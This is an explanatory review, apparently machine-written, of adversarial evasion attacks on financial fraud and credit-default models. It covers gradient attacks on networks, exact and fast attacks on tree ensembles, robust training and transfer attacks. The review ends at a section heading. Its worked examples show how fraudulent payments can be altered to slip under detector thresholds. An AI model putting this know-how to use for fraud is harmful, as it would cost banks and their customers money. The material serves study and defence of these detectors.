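# Evasion attacks on fraud detectors: do findings from feedforward networks hold for trees, sequence models and other architectures?

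## What is an evasion attack on a fraud detector, and what has been shown on feedforward networks?

A fraud detector is a program that scores how likely each transaction or application is to be fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and online lenders rely on them because nobody can check every payment by hand. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, cites a figure of 33.41 billion dollars for the worldwide cost of card fraud in 2024. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. The terminology is fairly settled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a taxonomy and glossary, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,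 Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

The detector is a function f that maps a record x to a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The record is a list of features such as the amount, the merchant category or the time since the last purchase. The bank picks a threshold and flags every record that scores above it. A fraudster evades the detector by getting a fraudulent record to score below the threshold. Credit scoring has the same form, with default in place of fraud, and several of the experiments below use loan data.

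The function can come from different families of model. A feedforward network (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) passes a fixed-length list of features through successive layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Random forests average the trees' outputs, while gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add them up. Recurrent networks process a customer's transactions in order and carry a running summary forward, while convolutional networks slide small filters along the sequence. Transformers compute how much weight to give each element of the input when processing every other element. Graph networks treat accounts, cards and merchants as nodes and pass information along the links between them. Zeng and colleagues describe gradient-boosted trees as a common choice in production, but the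 best-known attacks come from work on neural networks.

### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its derivatives, while one with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read outputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, divides attacks that use outputs into score-based attacks, which use the numerical output, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label, such as whether a payment was approved or declined. Both are query attacks when the attacker gets those outputs by submitting inputs to the target, the model the attacker wants to fool. A transfer attack can work without queries. The attacker trains a separate model, called the surrogate, uses white-box methods to build adversarial examples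 on it, and then submits them to the target.

The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. The experiments below mostly use the maximum norm, which lets every feature change at once, but none by more than ε. The dollar value of ε depends on how the researchers scaled the features, so budgets from different papers may not be comparable. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes 396,030 loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with amounts from 500 to 40,000 dollars and a standard deviation of about 8,357. For these loans, an ε of 0.1 lets the amount change by about 836 dollars if the features are scaled to unit variance, and by 3,950 dollars if they are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

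Financial records must also satisfy certain rules. A model usually receives a card's brand as a set of columns with a single 1 among zeros, and an attack that ignores this can produce a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. Similarly, the monthly instalment on a loan follows from its amount, interest rate and term. A feasible example is an altered record that satisfies all such rules. A mutability mask further restricts the attack to features the attacker could change. For example, a borrower can overstate their income but cannot edit a credit bureau's file. In practice, the mask is a vector of ones and zeros that multiplies the attack's step, so features marked zero do not change.

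An attack's success depends a good deal on when it applies the rules for valid records. Zeng and colleagues attacked a feedforward network on Lending Club data and discarded the invalid records afterwards, which left 3.7 feasible examples with a changed prediction, averaged over three runs. When they instead repaired each record after every step of the attack and applied a mask, they got 2,832.3 at the same budget, so the first count was low because of the crude attack rather than the model's robustness.

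### Why accuracy is the wrong yardstick

One of the public card datasets in *FraudBench* holds 284,807 transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. At that rate, 100,000 transactions would include 170 frauds. A program that approved all of them would catch no fraud but have an accuracy of 99.83%. A detector that caught 136 of the frauds and raised 500 false alarms would have a lower accuracy, 99.47%.

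Precision and recall describe the second detector better. Recall is the share of frauds it catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are fraud, here 136 of 636, or 21%. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of fraud, here 0.0017, for a random one. Robust PR-AUC is PR-AUC measured on attacked records.

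Many papers instead report AUROC (also ROC AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate record. Random scoring gives 0.5 however rare fraud is. AUROC is easy to compare between datasets, but false alarms can have little effect on it. Those 500 false alarms are only 0.5% of legitimate payments, yet they make up nearly four in five of the alerts an investigator has to open.

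### How a gradient-based attack chooses the change

Training a network means differentiating its loss L, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the true label y, with respect to the network's weights. A gradient-based attack differentiates the same loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

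x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

A small change η to the input x alters the loss by roughly the sum of each feature's change times the loss's derivative with respect to that feature. If no feature may move by more than ε, that sum is largest when every feature moves by the full ε, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.

Take a logistic model with two standardised features, the amount x₁ and the time since the card's previous purchase x₂, and a threshold of 0.5:

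f(x) = σ(z), with z = 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 1.0 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A fraudulent payment (y = 1) has features x = (1.0, −0.3). Its z is 0.44 and its score is 0.608, so the bank flags it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to x is (f(x) − y) times the weights, or −0.392 × (1.2, −0.8) = (−0.47, 0.31), and its signs are (−1, +1). A step of ε = 0.25 along these signs moves the payment to (0.75, −0.05), a somewhat smaller purchase after a somewhat longer wait. The step lowers z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5, to −0.06. The score falls to 0.485, and the payment goes through. If a mask freezes x₂, z falls by only 0.3, the score is 0.535, and the bank still flags the payment.

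Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a logistic model, this step is the worst change the budget allows. For a network, it only approximates the worst change. They also explain that tiny changes can have a large effect because the shift in z grows with the number of features. With 30 features and an average absolute weight of 1, an ε of 0.05 moves z by 1.5, enough to lower a score from 0.80 to 0.47.

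FGSM is a fast method and not an optimal one, a point that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes explicitly. It is still in use, for example as the main attack in *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of transferable attacks on card fraud detectors. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

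x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

Here Π is the projection back into the budget. Under the maximum norm, it clips any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents experiments supporting the hypothesis that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that uses only first derivatives. This class is large but excludes attacks that use no derivatives.

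Developers can also use both formulas to defend a network. In adversarial training, they add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits, giving clean and FGSM-altered images equal weight and recomputing the altered ones as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

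### Results on feedforward networks

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tests only a feedforward network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The attacks are white-box FGSM and PGD with ε = 0.05 on standardised features, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.01. AUROC fell from 0.7350 on clean records to 0.6584 under FGSM and 0.6575 under PGD, and accuracy fell from 0.813 to 0.743 under PGD. The portfolio's expected loss, calculated by multiplying each predicted default probability by the money at stake, rose by about 5%. Under PGD, AUROC fell further as ε increased, from about 0.712 at ε = 0.01 to about 0.56, not much better than chance, at ε = 0.10. FGSM and PGD gave nearly equal results at ε = 0.05, which suggests that the network's loss is close to linear for perturbations this small, so repeated steps gain little over one.

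Baviskar then trained the network on PGD examples. AUROC rose to about 0.743 on clean data and about 0.666 under PGD. Under attack, the calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual default rates, fell from 0.081 to about 0.03. Baviskar considers these results a meaningful gain in robustness, which seems to overstate the improvement in ranking. The network ranked borrowers slightly better with and without the attack, but PGD still lowered AUROC by 0.077, compared with 0.078 before the training.

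These AUROC figures also overstate what evasion alone would achieve, because they were computed with the records of both defaulters and people who repaid altered. The attack is untargeted and raises the loss on any record it alters, so it lowers scores for defaulters and raises them for people who repaid. Only the first change is evasion, since honest customers do not try to look like defaulters.

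This result is also not strictly about fraud. The abstract mentions fraud detection datasets, but the paper's demonstration uses an unnamed credit-default dataset and only outlines the extension to fraud. Baviskar leaves gradient-boosted trees and modern deep tabular models to future work. Five days later, in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a tree ensemble on Lending Club loans, using numerical estimates because tree ensembles don't provide gradients. Those models had a clean AUROC of 1.0000, while Niewzwaag and colleagues got about 0.90 on data from the same lender. A perfect score on loan default most likely means that some feature reveals the outcome, so it is hard to learn much from the attack's effect on these models.

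Niewzwaag and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a network with three hidden layers of 150 units. They changed only features an applicant could plausibly alter, such as stated income and the ratio of debt to income, to push defaulters towards the "fully paid" class. PGD at ε = 0.1, with features scaled from 0 to 1, lowered ROC AUC from 0.901 to 0.872. In preliminary runs without the restriction on features, the same budget lowered it to 0.74. The restricted attack reduced the share of defaulters the network caught from 77.3% to 69.7%, so roughly one in ten of those it used to catch got through. That would cost a lender a significant amount of money, but the network still caught most defaulters.

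Niewzwaag and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a ROC AUC of 0.895 on untouched records and 0.959 on attacked ones, so manipulation made defaulters easier to spot. They explain that the attack shifts a few features by a fixed amount and that the trained model learns to recognise the shift. Their logistic regression shows a similar jump, from 0.898 to 0.948. A fresh white-box attack cannot have caused that jump, because each step against a linear model can only move defaulters' scores towards those of good payers, which cannot raise the AUC. The attacked test records must therefore have been generated against another model, presumably the undefended one. If so, the high scores measure resistance to examples prepared in advance, and an attacker who recomputes the gradient on the hardened model could do considerably better.

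Zeng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on feedforward networks, using four datasets and measuring performance by PR-AUC. They attack a network with two hidden layers using CAPGD, a variant of PGD for tabular data, with ten steps and ε = 0.1 on standardised features. The masked attack in the table also repairs rule violations at every step.

| Dataset | Share of positives | Clean PR-AUC | Unconstrained attack | Masked, feasible attack | Masked attack after adversarial training |
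|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card fraud) | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | not run | not run |
| IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Lending Club (loan default) | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

Without constraints, the attack severely damages detection on three of the datasets. The unconstrained score of 0.105 on Lending Club is about what a ranking would get if it placed every default below every repaid loan. Constraints give no protection on Lending Club, because borrowers control features that the model relies on. They help on IEEE-CIS, where most of the useful signal is in fields the attacker cannot change, and an average of only 4.3 feasible examples changed the prediction. This is the only result here on real fraud data with realistic limits, and it shows the mildest effect.

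The results on CCFD, the other real fraud dataset, are weak evidence. Its features are anonymised, so Zeng and colleagues had no rules to enforce. They used a 10% sample and tested on a fifth of it, about 5,700 records with perhaps ten frauds. The clean PR-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.189 across runs, more than twice the drop that the attack caused. Adversarial training did not help there either (PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack was 0.580 with it and 0.598 without it), but that difference is not meaningful with so few frauds.

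### Two questions about every other model

All the network results above depend on derivatives that the attacker can compute. Zeng and colleagues could not apply CAPGD to XGBoost, because its score is flat between the split points of its trees, so they tested XGBoost with query attacks instead. For any family other than feedforward networks, we therefore need to establish separately whether an attacker can attack the model directly, by gradient or by query, and whether adversarial examples built on a feedforward network fool it. Success with one approach does not imply success with the other. An attacker who can query a tree ensemble may be able to evade it even without a usable gradient. A transformer that is easy to attack with white-box access may still correctly classify most adversarial examples built on someone else's feedforward network.

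## How can a tree ensemble be attacked when it has no useful gradient?

Each tree in an ensemble tests a record's features against thresholds until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed number. The thresholds divide the space of possible records into boxes. All records in the same box reach the same leaves and get the same score, so the score can change only at the boundaries between boxes.

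Take a detector made of three one-split trees. It adds 0.5 to the score if the amount, in hundreds of dollars, is above 5. It adds 0.4 if the card's average number of daily transactions is above 3, and 0.3 if the amount is above 8. The bank flags any payment that scores 0.6 or more. This gives six boxes:

| | Amount up to 5 | Amount above 5, up to 8 | Amount above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 daily transactions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 (flagged) |
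| More than 3 daily transactions | 0.4 | 0.9 (flagged) | 1.2 (flagged) |

A fraudulent payment of 840 dollars on a card with two transactions a day is the record (8.4, 2). It scores 0.8, so the bank flags it. A small enough change to either feature leaves the record in the same box, so both derivatives of the score are zero, and so is the gradient of any loss computed from the score. FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, and the sign of zero is zero, so it returns the payment unchanged. PGD computes the same zero at every step and returns it unchanged too. (Some versions of PGD begin at a random point within the budget, and those simply stay at that point.)

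Yet this payment is easy to disguise. Lowering the amount to 800 dollars, a change of less than 5%, means it no longer counts as above 8, so the payment scores 0.5 and goes through. An evaluator who ran only FGSM and PGD would still report that neither attack succeeded at any budget. These attacks failed because the zero gradient gave them no direction to follow. Robustness depends on the distance to the nearest unflagged box, which the gradient doesn't measure.

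Estimating the gradient numerically does not solve the problem. A finite-difference estimate changes one feature by a small step and divides the change in score by the size of the step. With a step of 0.1, the amount goes from 8.4 to 8.3 or 8.5, the score stays at 0.8 and the estimate is zero. A step of 0.5 downwards reaches 7.9, where the score is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which correctly indicates that a smaller amount lowers the score. A step of 0.5 upwards does not change the score, so the estimate is zero again.

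A finite-difference attack can make a tree ensemble look more robust than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost models trained on security data and averaged each model's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under ZOO, a finite-difference attack, a phishing detector averaged 0.980, compared with 0.981 on clean records. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, the same model averaged 0.362. On network-intrusion data, the averages were 0.886 under ZOO and 0.299 under Square Attack. Raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 made no difference on the phishing data. These are single runs on 300 records each, and the phishing features take only two or three values, so many of the altered records describe web addresses that could not exist. But both attacks were free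 to produce such records, so that freedom alone does not explain why only Square Attack found the weakness. Baviskar's numerical attack on a tree ensemble may have understated the model's vulnerability for the same reason as ZOO.

### Finding the nearest unflagged box exactly

An ensemble with hundreds of trees divides the input space into far too many constant-score boxes to check one by one. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) turned the search for an evading input into a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose software can solve. Such a program has a linear objective and constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. The attack is white-box because it needs every threshold and leaf value. A bank testing its own model has these, but an outsider would have to query the model or rely on attacks transferring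 from a surrogate model.

The program looks for a record that gets the other label and is as close as possible to the original. Its main variables are binary, one for the result of each distinct test. In the three-tree detector, a = 1 if the amount is at most 5, b = 1 if the amount is at most 8, and c = 1 if daily transactions are at most 3. The payment (8.4, 2) has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1.

Some combinations are impossible. An amount of at most 5 is also at most 8, so the program includes the constraint a ≤ b. It has one such constraint for each pair of neighbouring thresholds in a feature's sorted list.

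Further constraints link the tests to the leaves. Each leaf has a variable between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables within a tree must add up to 1. At each test with variable p, the variables of the leaves on the "true" side must add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p. If p is 1, every leaf variable on the false side must therefore be 0. Across the whole tree, these constraints set the variable of the leaf that the record would reach to 1 and all the others to 0. The ensemble's score is then the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its variable. In the example each tree has only one test, so we can write the score directly in terms of a, b and c.

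The objective uses the fact that the closest point in any box lies on its nearest wall. Bringing the amount down to 8 costs 0.4, and going on to 5 costs another 3.0. Raising daily transactions above 3 costs just over 1.0. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the whole program is:

minimise 0.4b + 3.0a + 1.0(1 − c)

subject to a ≤ b and 0.5(1 − a) + 0.4(1 − c) + 0.3(1 − b) < 0.6

The original values give a score of 0.8, which breaks the last constraint. Setting b = 1 lowers the score to 0.5, with an objective value of 0.4. Every other solution also requires a = 1 and has an objective value of at least 3.4, so the best attack is to lower the amount to 8.0.

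Kantchelian and colleagues wrote objectives for four distances: the number of changed features (L0), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest single change (L∞, the maximum norm from the previous section). The program can also enforce some of the rules for valid records. For example, if a card's brand occupies several columns, another linear constraint ensures that exactly one of them holds a 1. An evaluator can impose a mutability mask by fixing the variables for the tests on frozen features.

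When the solver finishes, it has proved that no closer adversarial example exists under the chosen distance and constraints. PGD offers no such guarantee on a neural network, because a failed search may only mean that the attack was too weak.

The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding any record with a positive score is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions, and the task is to find values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. For m clauses, they build m small trees, each of which returns 1 if its clause holds and −m if it does not, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. A method that was fast for all tree ensembles would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which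 nobody knows how to do. The proof concerns the worst case, and many trained ensembles are much easier.

### Symbolic prediction

Kantchelian and colleagues also designed an approximate attack that they could run millions of times. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and stops once the label flips.

Symbolic prediction finds the best change to a single feature without trying every threshold in the ensemble and rescoring the altered record each time. It walks down each tree and follows both branches at every test, dropping any branch that would require changing more than one feature. At each leaf reached by a change, it notes the feature, the range of values that leads there and the resulting shift in the tree's output. It then combines these notes across all the trees to find the best single change.

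The paper calls this an exponential improvement, which seems overstated. For an ensemble with |f| tests and |T| trees, its formulas give a running time of |f|·|T|·log(|f|/|T|) for rescoring and |f|·log|f| for symbolic prediction. With 1,000 trees of 15 tests each, symbolic prediction is about 280 times faster, ignoring constant factors. That is still a large saving, since a job that takes one minute with symbolic prediction would take more than four and a half hours with rescoring.

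The greedy search can make unnecessarily large changes because it counts how many features change and ignores how far each one moves. For the 840-dollar payment, it cuts the amount to 500 dollars because that gives the largest available drop in score, to 0, even though cutting it to 800 dollars would have been enough.

### The digit experiments of 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their attacks on the 2s and 6s from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They compared gradient-boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) and a random forest of 80 trees with five other models: two logistic regressions, a neural network with three small hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a model that takes the maximum of thirty linear classifiers for each digit. The logistic regressions misclassified 1.5% of test images, and the other models misclassified 0.20% or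 0.25%.

They then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distances. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest.

The comparison with the neural network is not quite fair. The solver found the true minimum for the trees, but the researchers had to use gradient descent and other approximate searches for the network and the support vector machine. These searches may have missed smaller changes, which would make both models look more robust than they are. The solver also handled the linear models exactly, and they were still more robust than the trees. So the trees were fragile on this task, but we can infer little about how trees and networks compare on fraud from a single task with 784 pixels that an attacker can change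 independently.

### Faster searches built for trees

LT-Attack, introduced in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), starts from a record that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. It represents each record by a "leaf tuple", the list of leaves the record reaches, one per tree. At each step, the attack considers valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, discards those that would restore the correct label, and moves to the remaining tuple whose box is closest to the original record. It stops when no such move reduces the distance. The researchers run the attack from 20 random starting points and keep the best result.

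An attack that moves along the decision boundary in small steps can get stuck in a corner where every small step either restores the correct label or increases the distance. Changing which leaf the record reaches in one tree can move it past such a corner. Checking a leaf change also takes little computation, because only that tree's output changes. On a digit model with 400 trees, the attack had about 368 leaf changes to choose from at each step, and checking them all took roughly as much computation as scoring one record.

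The table gives average results for boosted trees with features scaled from 0 to 1. Distance is the largest change to any feature, and times are per record.

| Dataset | Smallest possible change | Change found by LT-Attack | Time, exact program | Time, LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 27.5 s | 0.051 s |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.032 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
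| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.036 s |
| MNIST (ten digits) | 0.014 | 0.029 | 375 s | 0.237 s |

LT-Attack starts from a misclassified record, so it always succeeds when there is no limit on the size of the change. The useful measure is therefore how far its result is from the original record. On the tabular datasets, its changes were at most 25% larger than the minimum. On the ten-class image datasets they were about twice the minimum, so an evaluator who relied on LT-Attack there would overstate the model's robustness. On HIGGS, the minimum change needed to alter a prediction averaged only 0.4% of the features' range.

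A bank that wants to test a detector needs adversarial examples for thousands of frauds, and the methods above start from scratch for each one. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on the same ensemble keep changing the same features. On two datasets that they examined closely, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method attacks a few hundred records, counts which features change, and uses a statistical test to select 5% to 40% of the features. For the remaining records, it freezes all the other features, which makes many branches of the trees unreachable, and deletes those branches before it searches.

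Any adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also works on the full one, but the pruned search can miss examples that require changing a frozen feature. This happened for 6.4% of records on average and 11.8% in the worst case. A mixed version searches the full ensemble whenever the pruned search fails, so it finds an example whenever the full search would.

Cascioli and colleagues tested both versions with the exact program and with Veritas, an approximate search over compatible leaves, on ten datasets, using 10,000 records for each. The average speed-up was 7.7 times, and the largest was 35.9 times, for Veritas with pruning on a random forest trained on road-safety data, where the full search had taken 52 minutes. The mixed version gave smaller speed-ups, from none to about 7 times. None of the datasets concerns fraud, and the approach would help an attacker less if the most exploited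 features were ones a fraudster cannot change.

In these experiments, the time needed for exact search also depended heavily on the model. The exact program processed 10,000 records in 7.7 minutes against an XGBoost model of forest cover, but it reached the six-hour limit on random forests for six of the ten datasets. This makes random forests harder to analyse, but it doesn't mean they are harder to fool.

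*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts the integer program to search for weak spots without starting from a particular record. It defines a glitch as a small region where the output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises. A fraud detector would have one if it flagged payments of 790 and 810 dollars but passed an otherwise identical payment of 800. The three-tree detector has no glitches, because its score never falls when a feature rises. Finding a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but the paper's tool could usually handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half. It found glitches in almost every published model tested. These results do not measure evasion rates, because a glitch is useful to an evader only if a real fraud lies close to it.

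### Training trees to resist attack

Kantchelian and colleagues also used symbolic prediction in a defence called adversarial boosting. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of the ensemble so far. Before adding each tree, they attacked all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels per image, and added the results to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million adversarial images. They had to increase the depth of the trees from 4 to 6, and the test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

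An attacker had to change more pixels to fool the hardened model than to fool any other model in the study, but under the other three distances it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees. The solver could not finish on the hardened model within a day, so the researchers used the best attack it found in an hour. An unfinished search can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The hardened model may therefore be easier to fool than reported under all four distances, which makes its losses better established than its gain.

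Later methods build robustness into the choice of splits. Suppose a node contains legitimate payments of 3, 4 and 7.8 and frauds of 8.1, 8.2 and 9.5. An ordinary tree would split between 7.8 and 8.1, which separates the two classes perfectly. But if fraudsters can lower an amount by 0.5, two of the three frauds can get below that threshold. A robust criterion scores each split after fraudsters have made the most damaging changes they can. With this criterion, the tree would split at 7 instead, which causes one false alarm but leaves none of the frauds able to get below the threshold.

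*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several of these methods on data that included IEEE-CIS (online fraud) and 1,000 German credit records. Groot and Robust RF are random forests with robust splits. Robust Trees uses a similar criterion in gradient boosting, and Robust Boost combines one-split trees using a loss that accounts for attacks. The researchers measured accuracy under attack with an exact solver, so the figures reflect the worst change within the budget of 0.000152 for IEEE-CIS and 0.06 for German credit.

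| Method | IEEE-CIS, clean | IEEE-CIS, attacked | IEEE-CIS training time | German credit, clean | German credit, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Groot | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Robust RF | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Robust Trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s | 0.73 | 0.70 |
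| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On the fraud data, robust splits seem to prevent an almost total collapse under attack without reducing accuracy, but there are reasons for caution. If the features run from 0 to 1, the attack budget is only 0.015% of their range. Ordinary trees can fail under such small changes because their thresholds sit very close to actual data values, and a robust method can fix this by moving the thresholds slightly. Those small moves would not stop a fraudster who halves a payment. The budget is also puzzling because Gerlach and colleagues chose it so that attacks would overturn about 10% of a random forest's correct predictions, but the forest in the table loses 87% of them.

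The problem with accuracy described in the previous section also applies here. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can become more robust by mostly predicting the larger class, and a detector that approved every payment would have the same accuracy with and without an attack. Recall or PR-AUC would show whether the hardened models still catch fraud.

Results from other fields suggest that the benefit of robust splits varies widely. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact size of the smallest input change that makes boosted trees misclassify, with and without an earlier form of robust training. With robust training, the average rose from 0.014 to 0.270 on ten-digit MNIST but only from 0.004 to 0.009 on HIGGS, and it fell from 0.031 to 0.022 on the ijcnn benchmark.

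Gerlach and colleagues found that the time for exact verification of a tree ensemble's robustness grew exponentially, or nearly so, with both the depth and the number of trees. Groot and Robust RF models took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

### Feedzai's training on derived features

All these methods treat the model's inputs as numbers that an attacker can edit directly. In a real fraud detector, many inputs are summaries of other data, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but can change such a summary only indirectly. A study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), accounts for this constraint in both the attack and the training.

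Their attack alters the raw fields and then updates the derived features to match. Some updates can be calculated exactly. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200, including a current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Changing a payment's time makes the update harder, because it changes which other payments fall inside each time window. For busy groups, such as payments to a large merchant, the researchers look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as payments on one card, they train regression models to predict the new value. They drop the derived features that these models predict badly, which does not noticeably reduce the detector's performance.

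Melo and colleagues replace the usual distance with a score for the burden each change places on the fraudster, based on interviews with fraud experts. Disguising the network adds 3 points and disguising the location adds 4. Changing the time adds up to 18, and changing the amount adds up to 26. Replacing the card number adds 33, and switching to a completely different card adds 49. The total cannot exceed 100. The researchers describe the values as illustrative.

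The data contained about 34 million online and other card-not-present transactions from a payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The detector, a gradient-boosted ensemble built with LightGBM, caught 58% of frauds at a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate payments. The attacker could see the detector's scores. Even random search, with 500 tries per fraud, succeeded between about 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the cost limit. A greedy search, which tries every feature and makes the best change at each step, did better at nearly all limits.

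To defend the model, the researchers attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, continued boosting with the altered records included, and repeated this until performance levelled off. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, the range a bank might use. Moderate attacks reduced the original model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage. On unattacked data from the six test weeks, the adversarially trained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the original, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. Training on stronger attacks did not always give better protection, since a model trained without card changes resisted cheap attacks better than models trained with them.

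This is more relevant to banks than the digit experiments, since it uses real fraud data and changes a fraudster could plausibly make. But the test attacks used the same set of manipulations as the training attacks, with the same assumed costs, so the results do not show how the model would handle a new tactic. Hardening also makes the detector worse on clean data, even when no one is attacking. If it completely prevented a 30% loss during attacks and caused a 4% to 7% loss the rest of the time, it would be worthwhile once attacks occurred roughly 12% to 19% of the time. The protection is incomplete, so the real break-even point is higher, although it would be lower for the most aggressive attacks, which left the original detector useless.

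## Why would an example made to fool one model also fool another?

The attacks on trees in the previous section need either the ensemble's thresholds or many queries to it. A transfer attack can work without either, because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between the classes. If large payments on busy cards are often fraudulent, a logistic regression, a neural network and a tree ensemble will probably all give such payments high scores. A change that lowers one model's score will then tend to lower the others' scores.

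*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the same handwritten 3s and 7s. The two models learn similar weights. FGSM's step against a logistic regression depends only on the true label and the signs of the weights, so attacking either model alters an image in much the same way.

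Models of different kinds agree less closely. Take the three-tree detector again, which gives the 840-dollar payment (8.4, 2) a score of 0.8 and flags anything from 0.6 upwards. Suppose the attacker cannot see the trees and has trained a linear surrogate that flags a payment when

0.1 × amount + 0.1 × daily transactions ≥ 1.0

The surrogate gives the payment 1.04 and flags it. Both weights are positive, so FGSM lowers both features by the full budget:

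| Change to both features | Altered record | Surrogate's score | Trees' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (8.1, 1.7) | 0.98 (passes) | 0.8 (flagged) |
| −0.5 | (7.9, 1.5) | 0.94 (passes) | 0.5 (passes) |

The surrogate passes the payment once the change exceeds 0.2, but the trees pass it only once the change reaches 0.4. Both models treat a smaller amount as safer, but their thresholds differ. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary would therefore fail on the trees, while one that uses its full budget of 0.5 would succeed.

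A low transfer rate can result from the attack rather than from differences between the models. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticises earlier transfer studies for ignoring how the attack's properties affect the outcome.

### Sensitivity, alignment and complexity

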